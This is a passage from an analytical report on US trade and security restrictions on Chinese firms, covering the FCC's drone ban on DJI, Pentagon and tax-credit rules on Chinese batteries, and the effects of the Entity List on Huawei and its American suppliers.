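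The second part is harder for DJI to escape. Other foreign manufacturers can move production to the United States. DJI and Autel would remain listed even if they did the same, formed a joint venture with an American producer, or licensed their designs to one, according to Wiley's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action*, a client alert on the listing. The second part also covers DJI's communications and video equipment in general, so it affects handheld cameras as well as aircraft.

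The broader part proved too sweeping, and within weeks the FCC exempted drones and components on the Blue UAS list and products that meet the Buy American standard, which generally requires manufacture in the United States and mostly American components. It later exempted toy drones too, according to Morrison Foerster. Other foreign manufacturers need a conditional approval from the Pentagon. The first four approvals went to SiFly Aviation, Mobilicom, ScoutDI and Verge in March 2026. They expire on 31 December 2026, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), another client alert from Wiley. None of the four companies sells a cheap camera drone that could replace a DJI Mini.

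A manufacturer normally can't change a product once it is on the Covered List, even by updating its software, so the listing could have left existing drones with security flaws that nobody was allowed to fix. In January 2026 the FCC issued a waiver that permits updates to patch vulnerabilities and keep the drones working. The waiver helps owners, but it also lets DJI keep sending new software to drones already in American hands, which is what worries many security officials most.

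The rule works slowly because models the FCC approved earlier can stay on sale. In January 2026 the agency narrowed that exception by cancelling approvals DJI and Autel had received in the weeks before the listing. It didn't publish a list of the devices, but DJI told a federal appeals court that it had lost approvals for 14 products, five of them drones.

### What DJI has lost in 2026

In DJI's *Petitioners' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing from April, the company estimated its losses for the year like this:

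| Cause | Products | Estimated loss in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled authorizations | 5 drones and 9 other products | $700 million |
| New models it cannot launch in the United States | 25 drones and other products | $860 million |
| Total | 39 | $1.56 billion |

More than half of the estimated loss comes from products that had not yet gone on sale, which suggests that blocking new models does serious damage. But DJI produced the estimate to convince judges that it was suffering harm, and it gave the court no calculation to support it. The totals include products other than drones. They may also overstate the loss if some customers who couldn't buy a new DJI model bought an older one instead. If a photographer who would have paid $1,000 for the new model pays $800 for last year's, DJI loses $1,000 of sales on the blocked product but only $200 overall.

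Customers could still buy older models for much of the year. In June, Jancer (2026) told readers where to get the Avata 360 and the Lito 1 and X1 in *These Might Be the Last DJI Drones You'll Be Able to Buy*. By the end of November, McMullen (2026) reported in *Beat the U.S. drone ban with these Black Friday deals* that the ban was affecting retailers' stocks, and warned of a possible shortage. This is what one would expect from a rule that lets old models sell until they run out or go out of production, though a writer recommending discounts has a reason to urge readers to hurry.

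There seem to be no public figures for American drone sales by brand in 2026. The ASSURE project's published results use Remote ID data that end in November 2025, a month before the listing, so they can't show the listing's effect. Even the next year's data might show little change if owners keep flying the DJI drones they have. Monthly sales from large retailers, or import records that separate drones from DJI's cameras, would show any effect sooner.

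The FCC has proposed two further restrictions that would remove older models from sale:

- On 17 July, two FCC offices proposed to prohibit the import and marketing of previously authorized drones, components and video equipment from nine companies, including XAG, a Chinese maker of farm drones. sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026), written by a drone lawyer, stresses that people could still fly drones they already own. Days later, Moon (2026), in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, reported that the agency wanted to act against several firms suspected of relabelling DJI hardware.
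- In August, the agency proposed to withdraw approved DJI drones with lidar, thermal cameras or aerosol systems, according to Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*. Lidar measures distances with laser light, and ordinary camera drones use it to avoid obstacles. The proposal would therefore affect consumer models such as the Air 3S, Mini 5 Pro and Avata 360, as Space War's *The FCC's August 2026 notice would retroactively pull sales clearance* (2026) points out.

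The July proposal addresses relabelling, a loophole that had already appeared with cameras under Section 889. Without the proposal, a customer who couldn't find a new DJI drone might buy one sold under an unfamiliar name.

Of the people and organisations that commented on the August proposal by 2 September, 98.6% opposed it, and even Skydio would not fully endorse it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. People who depend on DJI drones had much more reason to comment than anyone else, so the percentage is a poor measure of public opinion. Skydio's reluctance is more striking because the company stands to gain from a weaker DJI. Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December 2026.

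### Two lawsuits

DJI is fighting its Pentagon and FCC listings in separate courts, and a victory in one case wouldn't settle the other.

DJI has made more progress against the Pentagon. On 14 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the list of Chinese military companies. Godoy and Freifeld report that the judges rejected three of DJI's four arguments, including its claim that the Pentagon had denied it due process, but accepted the fourth, that the public evidence did not support the finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industrial base. The lower court may now examine the classified evidence and could still uphold the listing. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*.

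Winning its court challenge to the designation would reopen Defense Department contracts to DJI only in theory, because Congress has separately barred the military from using Chinese-made drones. A win could help DJI's reputation with private customers. The company told the court that the designation had cost it business deals. But its new models would still need FCC authorization.

DJI's case against the FCC is at an early stage. In January 2026 DJI asked the agency to reconsider the ban, and in February it petitioned the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The FCC (2026) asked the court to dismiss the petition because FCC staff had made the decision, and the law requires a company to seek the full commission's review before it sues. DJI replied that the ban took effect immediately and that the FCC has no deadline for answering, so the agency could keep the case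 out of court indefinitely by not acting. DJI asked the court to put the case on hold for six months. The court doesn't appear to have ruled.

### Spying, dependence and the lack of a substitute

American officials consider DJI a security risk whether or not its drones have already spied on Americans. A drone records detailed images and its own location, and its maker controls the software. Officials argue that China's intelligence laws could force a company to hand over data or send out a harmful update. They also worry about DJI's ties to the Chinese state. The Uyghur Human Rights Project reports that DJI has received investment from Chinese state-owned enterprises and has supplied the police who watch the Uyghur population in Xinjiang. DJI denies that the Chinese military owns or controls it.

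Dependence on one supplier is a risk even if its software is harmless. If Beijing stopped DJI's exports and support during a crisis, police forces, fire departments and power companies could lose spare parts and updates at the same time. China's 2024 sanctions on Skydio, which cut off its main battery supply, made this danger easier to imagine. DJI's customers can therefore cite the 96% figure as evidence of how much harm a ban would do, while the ban's supporters can cite it as evidence of China's leverage.

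Technical tests have been more favorable to DJI. In 2021 a publicly released Pentagon assessment cleared two models made for government customers, although the department then said that the release was unauthorized and that it still considered DJI's products a potential threat. *DJI Drone Security Evaluation* (2026) compared retail and business versions of the Air 3S and Matrice 4E and found no supply chain tampering or unauthorized hardware changes. Its summary also names updates as a possible source of weaknesses, and a clean result for current software can't rule out a harmful later version.

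DJI has repeatedly asked for an official audit. In its court filing, the company argued that no security agency, as far as it knew, had specifically investigated its products, and that its name did not appear in the assessment behind the FCC listing. The FCC's drone entry followed a decision about foreign production in general. That approach makes sense if the danger is China's power over the manufacturer, which inspecting individual drones can't measure, but an audit would be the obvious way to check for a flaw in the product.

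Police groups accept that a risk exists but object to losing their equipment before they have a comparable replacement. Einhorn and Versprille (2025) report in *Police concerned about ban on Chinese-made drones* that some consider the ban itself a security threat because it could ground thousands of aircraft. The restrictions have raised costs for poorer departments, according to Diaz (2026) in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*. Jon Beal, who heads the Law Enforcement Drone Association, described Chinese drones as "light years ahead" of American ones. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily repeated his remark in *U.S. Curb on Chinese Drones Hurts American Users* (2026).

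At the Army's price of about $17,000, replacing 25,000 DJI police and fire drones would cost around $430 million. Many departments would need something simpler and cheaper, and they would have replaced some of their drones within a few years anyway. The extra cost is therefore probably lower, but local governments would have to pay it unless states or Congress did.

State transport departments have already lost equipment. DroneXL reported that Oregon's aviation department surveyed 25 departments and found 467 drones grounded or restricted. Wisconsin lost its whole fleet and Colorado lost 90%. The survey also estimated the national cost at between $50 million and $2 billion, but the count of drones is much better evidence. The top of the cost range is 40 times the bottom. Replacing the 467 drones would cost only about $23 million even at $50,000 each, so the estimate must include many other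 drones or other kinds of loss.

Farmers may have the fewest alternatives. They use large drones to spray crops, and DroneXL found that they still had no workable replacement for DJI's months after the December listing. The July proposal covers XAG, the obvious alternative, and the August proposal covers aerosol systems. Both would restrict only future purchases, so farmers could keep using the machines they have until they wear out.

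Ordinary owners have also objected. Many supported DJI's products when the FCC invited comments on the company's request for reconsideration (Razdan, *Is the US banning drones from China*, June 2026). The ACLU's *Drones for Them Not Us* (2026) raises the concern that police and delivery companies will keep flying drones while the public finds them hard to buy. It cites an amateur in Texas whose drone photographs showed blood from a slaughterhouse flowing into a waterway and led to criminal charges.

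## Why have restrictions on Chinese batteries moved so little of the market?

The American measures aimed directly at Chinese battery makers are mostly Pentagon purchasing rules, and the Pentagon buys a tiny share of the world's batteries. Tariffs and tax-credit rules also affect private buyers, and they helped keep Chinese cells out of most new American electric cars. But North America uses only about 8% of the world's vehicle batteries, and Chinese makers have gained market share in most other places.

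A battery pack contains many cells, and inside each cell lithium moves between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. The cathode material largely determines the price. Nickel-based materials cost more than lithium iron phosphate (LFP) but store more energy for their weight.

### China's share, from the pack down to the powder

CATL, based in Ningde, China, is the largest maker of batteries for both vehicles and power grids. Sina Auto's *全球EV电池市场* (2026) gives vehicle figures from SNE Research, a South Korean market research firm. Hughes's *2025 BESS cell and system shipments* (2026) gives grid storage figures from the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence.

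| Maker | Vehicle batteries, January–October 2026 | Grid storage cells, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CATL | 38.4% | 20% |
| BYD | 15.6% | 10% |
| EVE Energy | 3.8% | about 12% |
| Hithium | outside the top ten | about 12% |
| Chinese firms in the top ten | 73.6% (seven firms) | over 90% (ten firms) |
| LG Energy Solution (South Korea) | 7.8% | outside the top ten |
| Panasonic (Japan) | 3.5% | outside the top ten |

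CATL's share of grid storage fell from 32% in 2023 to 29% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, but this is little evidence that the American restrictions worked. The whole market nearly doubled in 2025, CATL shipped more cells than the year before, and the firms that outgrew it were also Chinese.

China's lead is greatest in battery materials. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that almost all LFP cathode material comes from China, along with most graphite for anodes and most precursors, the intermediate compounds used in nickel-based cathodes. China is also the largest refiner of lithium, cobalt and graphite. A car can therefore have Korean cells and still depend on China. The agency's commentary *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) estimates that more than 70% of the electric vehicles built outside China rely on Chinese batteries or components.

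### What the Pentagon rules reach

In December 2023 Congress barred the Defense Department from buying batteries from CATL, BYD, Envision Energy, EVE Energy, Gotion High-tech and Hithium (The Standard, *BYD and CATL face hit in Pentagon batteries ban*). The ban starts in October 2027. It does not cover commercial purchases (Bloomberg Law, *US to Ban Pentagon Battery Purchases From China's CATL, BYD*, 2024), so carmakers can still buy from all six. The House has also passed the *Decoupling from Foreign Adversarial Battery Dependence Act*, which would apply the same ban to the Department of Homeland Security.

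The Pentagon added CATL to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which CATL called a mistake. Four months later, CATL raised about $4.6 billion by selling shares in Hong Kong. It was still on the list after the June 2026 update, according to Tribune's *United States adds popular Chinese firms to Pentagon's "Chinese military company" list* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 58.6% higher than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *CATL's third-quarter revenue rises 58.6% as net profit grows 14.5%* (2026).

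Investors could be unconcerned because, by a rough calculation, the armed forces would buy only a small share of the batteries used in America. The IEA's figures imply that American electric vehicles took about 120 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries in 2025 and grid storage about 60 GWh. If the armed forces bought 1 GWh a year, enough for about 11,000 electric cars of average American size, that would be 0.6% of the 180 GWh total. Five times as much would still be under 3%, and CATL would lose only the part it had been supplying.

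The third rule goes further into the product. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition of advanced batteries*, which Congress enacted in December 2025, the Pentagon must buy batteries whose working materials and technology do not come from a "foreign entity of concern", a category that includes the six makers. A battery qualifies for the main exception if it meets three conditions:

- A firm outside that category carries out the final assembly.
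- More than 95% of the cost of the cell's working materials, such as the cathode, anode and separator, comes from other sources.
- The maker uses no technology licensed from such an entity.

The rule applies to new weapons programmes from January 2028, to standard batteries shared between weapons from January 2029, and to existing programmes from January 2031. It exempts phones, laptops and office medical equipment, and the Pentagon can waive it for a year at a time if it can't get enough suitable batteries at reasonable cost. These rules aim to remove Chinese batteries from military equipment, so it is too early to call them a failure, though they were never likely to reduce CATL's sales much.

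### Camp Lejeune

One removal happened well before any of these deadlines. In 2023 Duke Energy, a large American electricity company, installed an 11-megawatt CATL storage system at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. Members of Congress objected that it could give China a way to disrupt the base or the grid. Duke said the system had no connection to the base's computer networks, but disconnected the batteries in December 2023. Two months later it promised to remove them and phase CATL out of its civilian projects.

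No law required Duke to do this, since it owned the batteries and the Pentagon's purchasing ban was nearly four years away. Political pressure thus influenced a private company's decision that the ban did not cover. But Duke was unusually exposed to that pressure because it operates on a military base and state regulators set its prices. A developer with a single battery site in Texas has much less to fear from it.

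The Camp Lejeune system was also very small. Even if it could run for four hours at full power, it would hold 44 megawatt-hours, about 0.04% of the storage-cell capacity that CATL shipped in 2025.

### Tariffs and tax credits

A tariff is a tax on imports, so it raises the price for every American buyer of a Chinese battery, including those who do no business with the government. In September 2024 the United States raised its main tariff on Chinese batteries for electric vehicles from 7.5% to 25%. The same increase for grid batteries took effect in January 2026. The Trump administration added other tariffs in 2025 and has changed them repeatedly.

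Through tax credits, the government offers buyers or manufacturers money on conditions about where the battery comes from. Unlike under a ban, a buyer may still choose a Chinese battery but gives up the money.

The 2022 climate law offered buyers of new electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. From 2024, a car lost the credit if its battery contained components from a "foreign entity of concern", which for this purpose included any company based in China. From 2025, the same applied to the battery's critical minerals. The rule had a large loophole, because leasing companies could claim a separate credit without these sourcing conditions and pass the money on to the driver. Congress ended both credits for cars acquired after 30 September 2025.

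Congress kept the credits for battery factories and for grid storage, but in July 2025 it added new limits on Chinese involvement. A firm controlled from China can't claim them. Other firms have to show that enough of their costs went to suppliers outside a class that the law calls "prohibited foreign entities", which covers Chinese companies generally as well as those on the Pentagon's list. The test is a simple ratio:

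*qualifying share = (total cost of the relevant materials or components − the part from prohibited entities) ÷ total cost*

For grid storage projects that start construction in 2026, the share must be at least 55%, rising in steps to 75% after 2029. For battery cells, the minimum is 60% in 2026 and 85% after 2029. Storage projects that began construction before 2026 are exempt, which gave developers a good reason to start early and keep using Chinese cells.

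The storage credit is usually worth 30% of a project's cost, which gives private buyers an incentive to avoid Chinese cells. Owners of small shops with Hikvision cameras never had a comparable incentive. Suppose a developer plans a $150 million project with $100 million of components, including $50 million of Chinese cells. The qualifying share is 50%, so the project fails the test and gets no credit. Cells from elsewhere might cost $75 million, which would raise the project's cost to $175 million. But the project would then earn a $52.5 million credit, so the developer would pay $122.5 million after the credit, $27.5 million less than with Chinese cells.

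| Measure | When it applies | Buyers it affects | Largest part of 2025 US demand it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ban on six makers | From October 2027 | Defense Department | Probably under 3% |
| Sourcing rules for the car credit | 2024 to September 2025 | Car buyers who wanted the credit | 67% |
| 25% tariff on vehicle batteries | Since September 2024 | All importers | 67% |
| 25% tariff on grid batteries | Since January 2026 | All importers | 33% |
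| Sourcing rules for the storage credit | Projects started since January 2026 | Developers who want the credit | 33% |

The last column overstates what each rule achieved. Some car buyers earned too much to claim the credit, many leased, and some would have chosen a car with Korean or Japanese cells anyway.

### Which measures changed trade and factory building

The Pentagon's measures cannot have been the main cause of anything that happened by 2025, because the ban on the six makers had not started and CATL's listing did not yet restrict contracts. The tariff on vehicle batteries and the conditions on the car credit were in force.

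That year, Chinese makers' share of electric car batteries fell to just over 5% in the United States, the only major market where the IEA found a decline. In the European Union, which had no comparable sourcing rule, Chinese makers supplied more than half the market, almost double their share in 2023. LFP cells, the Chinese speciality, also lost nearly half of their already small share of American vehicle batteries. The IEA attributes this to both the higher tariffs and the credit's sourcing conditions. Because the two overlapped, the figures don't separate their effects.

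The rules explain at most part of the gap between 5% and Europe's 50%. Tesla had worked with Panasonic for years, and General Motors, Ford and Stellantis had formed partnerships with Korean makers. Chinese firms never had a large share of the American car battery market. The restrictions seem to have kept Chinese suppliers out more than they displaced them, as with Huawei and the big American phone companies.

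Grid storage, by comparison, had a lower tariff and no sourcing test until 2026, and American developers relied heavily on Chinese cells. That reliance fits the idea that rules for private buyers matter, but battery chemistry could also explain it, since more than 90% of grid storage uses LFP cells and Korean firms had concentrated on nickel-based ones. The first full year of data under the new storage rules will be a better test.

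Simple before-and-after price comparisons can overstate the effect of American tariffs. Battery packs in China were 20% cheaper than in North America in 2022 and 30% cheaper by 2025. For every $100 a pack cost in China, it cost $125 in North America in 2022 and $143 in 2025. But the gap between China and Europe widened by about as much, from 25% to 35%, although Europe had not adopted the American measures. Fierce competition inside China, with some material producers selling at a loss, probably explains much of both increases.

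For factories, the production credit mattered most. It pays manufacturers $35 for each kilowatt-hour of cells they make in the United States. Without public support, production costs there and in Europe are up to 50% higher than in China. If a Chinese cell costs $60 per kilowatt-hour to make, an American one could therefore cost $90. A 25% tariff raises the cost of the Chinese cell to $75, which is still less than the American cell. The credit lowers the cost of the American cell to $55.

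LG Energy Solution, the largest Korean battery maker, is an example of how much the industry depends on American credits. It reported operating earnings of more than $400 million in 2024, but without the credits it would have lost about $650 million, according to the IEA. Its investment spending rose from around $3 billion in 2021 to about $9 billion in 2024, much of it in North America. US battery manufacturing capacity grew by about 50% in 2025.

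Most new battery plants need more than five years to get close to their planned output. Even leaving out their joint ventures with Asian makers, companies based in North America owned more than 35% of American battery capacity in 2025, but they made about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year.

The end of the car credit then hurt the firms that the policy had helped. From January to October 2026, vehicle battery use in North America fell by 20.6%, to 96 GWh. Use of LG's batteries fell by 42%, and use of batteries from SK On, another Korean maker, fell by 46%. These two firms account for about four-fifths of the regional decline. The combined world share of the three big Korean makers fell by four percentage points, to 12%, while that of the seven leading Chinese firms rose by 3.2 points. BYD increased its battery use outside China by 78%.

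On these figures, further American restrictions on car batteries would have little effect on Chinese makers' world share. If Chinese makers still supply about 5% of the vehicle batteries in a region that uses 8.4% of the world's total, excluding them completely would reduce that share by about 0.4 percentage points.

### Ford's licence from CATL

Some American companies wanted CATL's technology without importing its cells. In February 2023 Ford announced a $3.5 billion factory in Marshall, Michigan, to make LFP cells under licence from CATL. Ford owns the factory, employs the workers, and pays CATL for the cell design and production know-how. Ford later cut the planned capacity from 35 GWh a year to 20 GWh. In December 2025 it announced that a plant in Kentucky would use the licensed technology to make grid storage cells.

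Under this kind of deal, CATL gives up the cell sale and collects a royalty instead. The companies have not published their terms, but a hypothetical example shows the rough scale. If Ford bought 20 GWh of cells a year from CATL at $60 per kilowatt-hour, CATL would receive $1.2 billion and, at its 2025 company-wide operating margin of 18%, earn $216 million. Under a licence with a 3% royalty, it would receive $36 million, nearly all of it profit. CATL would lose 97% of the revenue and about five-sixths of the profit, but it would not have to build a factory or pay a tariff. If the tariff and the credit rules would have stopped Ford from buying the cells anyway, the $36 million is a gain.

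CATL also keeps its lead. In 2026, its cells went into vehicles at a rate of more than 500 GWh a year, about 26 times the planned output of the Michigan plant, so CATL will continue to gain production experience much faster than Ford. When CATL develops a better cell, Ford will need a new agreement or its own research.

Supporters of licensing can reply that Chinese companies once learned in much the same way from foreign partners, and that a factory in Michigan would still be there if relations with Beijing broke down. Opponents in Congress object to American money, including the tax credits, going to a company on the Pentagon's blacklist. The argument depends on whether Ford could run and improve the line without CATL's engineers.

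Under the July 2025 tax law, a factory that licenses technology from a listed Chinese company can lose its tax credits if royalties continue beyond ten years, or if the licensor doesn't hand over all the know-how needed to produce without its help. Licences signed or modified since the law took effect also disqualify a factory. Ford's 2023 agreement with CATL predates that cut-off, so competitors would find it hard to copy. The Pentagon's rules are stricter. From 2028, new weapons programmes generally can't use cells made with CATL's licensed technology, even if American workers make them from American materials.

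### Skydio's missing batteries

Replacing a finished Chinese product doesn't help much if an essential part still comes from China. In October 2024, China imposed sanctions on Skydio over sales to Taiwan. Skydio had moved most of its supply chain out of China, but not its batteries, and Chinese officials told its battery supplier, a factory in Dongguan, to stop dealing with it. The factory belonged to TDK, a Japanese company, but that didn't protect Skydio because the factory was in China.

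Skydio began rationing its stock of batteries, supplying only one with each new drone. It did not expect another supplier to start deliveries until the spring of 2025, about six months later. Its X10 drone flies for at most about 40 minutes on a charge, so police and fire crews normally carry several batteries and swap them. With only one, a crew searching for a missing person has to land the drone and wait for the battery to recharge.

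Finding a new supplier was hard because China makes about 99% of the cells in consumer and commercial drones, according to The Next Web. American suppliers of motors and batteries need six months or more to fill an order, while Chinese suppliers need weeks. A new cell plant takes two to four years to build. Skydio plans to spend $3.5 billion over five years to expand production, with more than $1 billion going to American suppliers.

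The FCC's drone ban exempts products that meet the Buy American standard, which requires only 65% American components by cost, so a manufacturer can still qualify with Chinese battery cells and motors in the other 35%.

### China's controls on battery exports

China has required export permits for graphite since December 2023. In July 2025 it also began to require Chinese firms to get a licence before transferring abroad the technology for making LFP cathode material or processing lithium. American companies that hope to copy Ford's arrangement may therefore need Beijing's permission as well as a licensing deal that Washington accepts.

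A wider set of controls followed in October 2025, covering cathode and anode materials, the machinery and technology to produce them, and finished batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. The limit on finished batteries would have affected few buyers, because the best ordinary LFP cells store about 205 watt-hours per kilogram and the best nickel-based cells about 265. The controls on materials and machinery were more serious, since the new American and European factories need both. Cathode material alone makes up 25–30% of the cost of an LFP cell.

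China paused the October controls for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The pause did not cover the July 2025 licensing rule.

Two weeks later, China also extended its suspension of stricter checks on graphite exports to the United States, until 27 January 2027. But Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China still bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Companies that make batteries for the Pentagon therefore have to find other sources of any graphite subject to Chinese export controls, well before the American rule on cell materials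 begins to apply in 2028.

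## What does an Entity List designation do to a supplier?

The Entity List, like China's controls on graphite, cuts a firm off from things it needs to buy but leaves its customers free to order from it. The damage depends on whether the firm relies on a part, tool or program that it can't get elsewhere. Huawei's phones relied on one, and their sales collapsed. Huawei's network equipment, Hikvision's cameras and DJI's drones were much less exposed.

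### From American parts to Taiwanese chips

BIS published the first Entity List in 1997 to keep American goods away from organisations developing weapons of mass destruction. It now lists firms on much wider grounds, as Crosignani, Han and colleagues describe in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024). Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a firm by majority vote. Removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a firm on the list.

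Low-tech American goods can usually go to China without a licence. A listed firm's suppliers may need one even for these, depending on the terms of its entry. For SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, BIS presumes refusal only for items that are needed specifically to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. (A smaller number means a more advanced process, which fits more transistors into the same area.)

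BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, accusing it of violating American sanctions on Iran. Huawei designed its own phone processors through its subsidiary HiSilicon, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them. Because the chips came from Taiwan and had little American content, TSMC could keep supplying them, which left a large gap in the listing.

In May 2020 BIS closed most of that gap by extending its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad. It tightened the rule again in August. Foreign factories now needed a licence to supply Huawei with chips made with certain American equipment or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, so TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

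Losing one input that can't be replaced can matter more than losing many that can be replaced at a higher price. Suppose a drone contains $300 of parts, $60 of them American, and substitutes cost 25% more. Losing the American parts adds $15, or 5%, to the cost of the drone's parts. A phone might have the same proportion of American parts, but if no factory that can make its processor will supply the company, the company can't build the phone at any price.

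The restrictions on Huawei were never complete. Intel and Qualcomm had licences to sell it some chips until May 2024, when the Commerce Department revoked them, according to a 2024 article by Matthew Eitel for the think tank CEPA.

### Huawei's phones and networks

By June 2020 Huawei was the world's largest smartphone maker. It stockpiled chips before TSMC's shipments ended, and its 2020 accounts are consistent with heavy buying. Operating cash flow fell to 35.2 billion yuan from 91.4 billion in 2019, although revenue rose.

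The stockpile could not sustain a phone business of that size for long. In Fortune (2021), an analyst at Counterpoint Research predicted that the restrictions could wipe out some $30 billion of Huawei's revenue in 2021. Revenue from the consumer business, which also sells watches and other devices, halved that year to 243.4 billion yuan, a drop of about $38 billion. Huawei had lost access to advanced chips and to Google's Android services, including the apps that buyers in Europe expect but buyers in China already do without.

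Part of the fall in revenue came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. Honor could not get enough parts while it belonged to a company on the Entity List. Li (2022), in *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop*, reported that asset sales also helped raise Huawei's net profit by 76% in 2021, so profit is a poor guide to how the company was doing that year. Honor went on making phones under its new owners, so some of the sales Huawei lost continued at another company, as happened with Dahua's American business.

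Huawei's network business held up much better than its consumer business. Revenue from telephone carriers fell 7% in 2021, while sales to other businesses and public bodies rose 2%, according to TechNode (2022). The consumer business therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of the fall in Huawei's total revenue. Even the fall in carrier revenue may have had little to do with chips. *Huawei grew in 2020 thanks to China* (2021), from the trade site Telecoms.com, attributed the carrier business's flat sales in 2020 to some countries' bans on Huawei in their 5G networks.

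Base stations are easier than phones to build without the latest chips. They run on mains power and have room for larger, less efficient processors. They also sell in much smaller numbers, so a stockpile lasts longer. A stockpile of 20 million advanced chips would last about five weeks if a company made 200 million phones a year with one chip in each, but ten years if it made 500,000 base stations a year with four in each.

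Huawei's total revenue, from its annual reports, fell sharply and then recovered:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 604 | | |
| 2018 | 721 | +19% | |
| 2019 | 859 | +19% | BIS lists Huawei |
| 2020 | 891 | +4% | TSMC stops shipping chips |
| 2021 | 637 | −29% | Consumer revenue halves |
| 2022 | 642 | +1% | |
| 2023 | 704 | +10% | Phones return with a Chinese-made chip |
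| 2024 | 862 | +22% | |
| 2025 | 881 | +2% | |

The first five figures are from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* and the latest is from Huawei (2026). If revenue had stayed at its 2020 level, Huawei would have taken in about 730 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) more over the next five years. The loss was probably larger than that, since revenue had been growing by 19% a year before the listing.

The recovery began in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. Consumer revenue rose 38% in 2024, and in 2025 Huawei was again the top phone seller in China, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, it had 23% of the Chinese market, or about 15 million phones, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026). Its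 shipments rose 19% from a year earlier, while the market shrank by 4%.

Huawei's total revenue makes its recovery look more complete than it is. Consumer revenue was 344.5 billion yuan in 2025, still about 30% below its 2020 level. New businesses made up some of the difference. Revenue from Huawei's car technology unit grew by 72% that year to 45 billion yuan, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025* (2026). That increase was about as large as the increase in the whole company's revenue.

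Replacing foreign technology is also expensive. Huawei spent 26% of its revenue on research and development in the first half of 2026, and its net profit fell by 36% even though revenue rose by nearly 10%. Higher prices for memory chips and other components caused part of the fall.

### Why cameras and drones were less exposed

Hikvision and DJI are also on the Entity List, but neither suffered a collapse like that of Huawei's phone business. Hikvision's worldwide revenue rose after its listing, and DJI blames the losses it expects in 2026 on the FCC's rules, not on a shortage of parts.

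The most likely reason is that a security camera or small drone doesn't need a processor as advanced as a leading smartphone's. China has many older production lines that can make suitable chips. The 2020 rule that cut HiSilicon off from TSMC wasn't aimed at camera makers, but they lost their main source of processors. Hikvision and its competitors kept making cameras, but only by using stored chips or finding other suppliers.

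This explanation rests mostly on the two companies' sales. Comparing the parts in Hikvision cameras or DJI drones made before and after the listing would test it better by showing which American components the companies replaced, which they still managed to buy, and whether quality suffered.

### What happened to American suppliers

A listing also affects the American firms that had been selling to the listed company. To measure this effect, Crosignani and colleagues searched a commercial database of business relationships for all 732 Chinese organisations that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists. They found 92 listed customers with a total of 357 American suppliers.

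The researchers then compared each affected supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after it. The comparison firms also exported to China, but BIS had not listed any of their customers, or had not yet done so. Both groups faced the same tariffs and the same Chinese economy, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the listing.

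The affected suppliers went further than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50–75% more often than comparison firms did and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the listing alerted suppliers to the risk of further controls, or that suppliers feared an unlisted customer would pass their goods to a listed one. Unlike a shop that buys a Hikvision camera, a supplier can face penalties if its goods reach a listed company.

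The researchers found no sign that the suppliers gained new customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. The number of American customers did not change significantly, and customers in the European Union or in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea did not make up a larger share. American customers' share rose, but only because the total fell. For example, if a supplier has 20 customers, eight of them American, and loses two Chinese ones, its American share rises from 40% to 44% without any new business.

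The affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% in the weeks around a listing, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. That was a loss of about $857 million in market value per supplier, or some $130 billion across the 156 firms with share price data. In the following years, the affected firms' revenue was 8.6% lower than the comparison suggested it would have been, and employment was 7.1% lower. Their investment did not clearly change.

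The $130 billion measures only the immediate fall in share prices, though people often cite it as the cost of export controls. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later studied the mutual funds that owned these shares and found that prices had recovered. They think the pressure to sell may have eased, or investors may have come to expect higher returns for holding the shares. The falls in revenue and employment are better evidence of lasting harm to the suppliers. None of these figures includes any benefit to national security, so they can't show whether the policy was worthwhile.

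### How listed firms adapted

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies lost more American suppliers than similar unlisted firms did but gained more Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. Foreign companies that already sold to the listed companies earned more revenue after the listings, especially those in countries allied with the United States. One example is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip production machines, which sold equipment to China for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports.

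However, the database counted relationships and did not measure product quality. When Huawei moved from TSMC to SMIC, its number of suppliers would have stayed the same, but SMIC's factories were years behind TSMC's.

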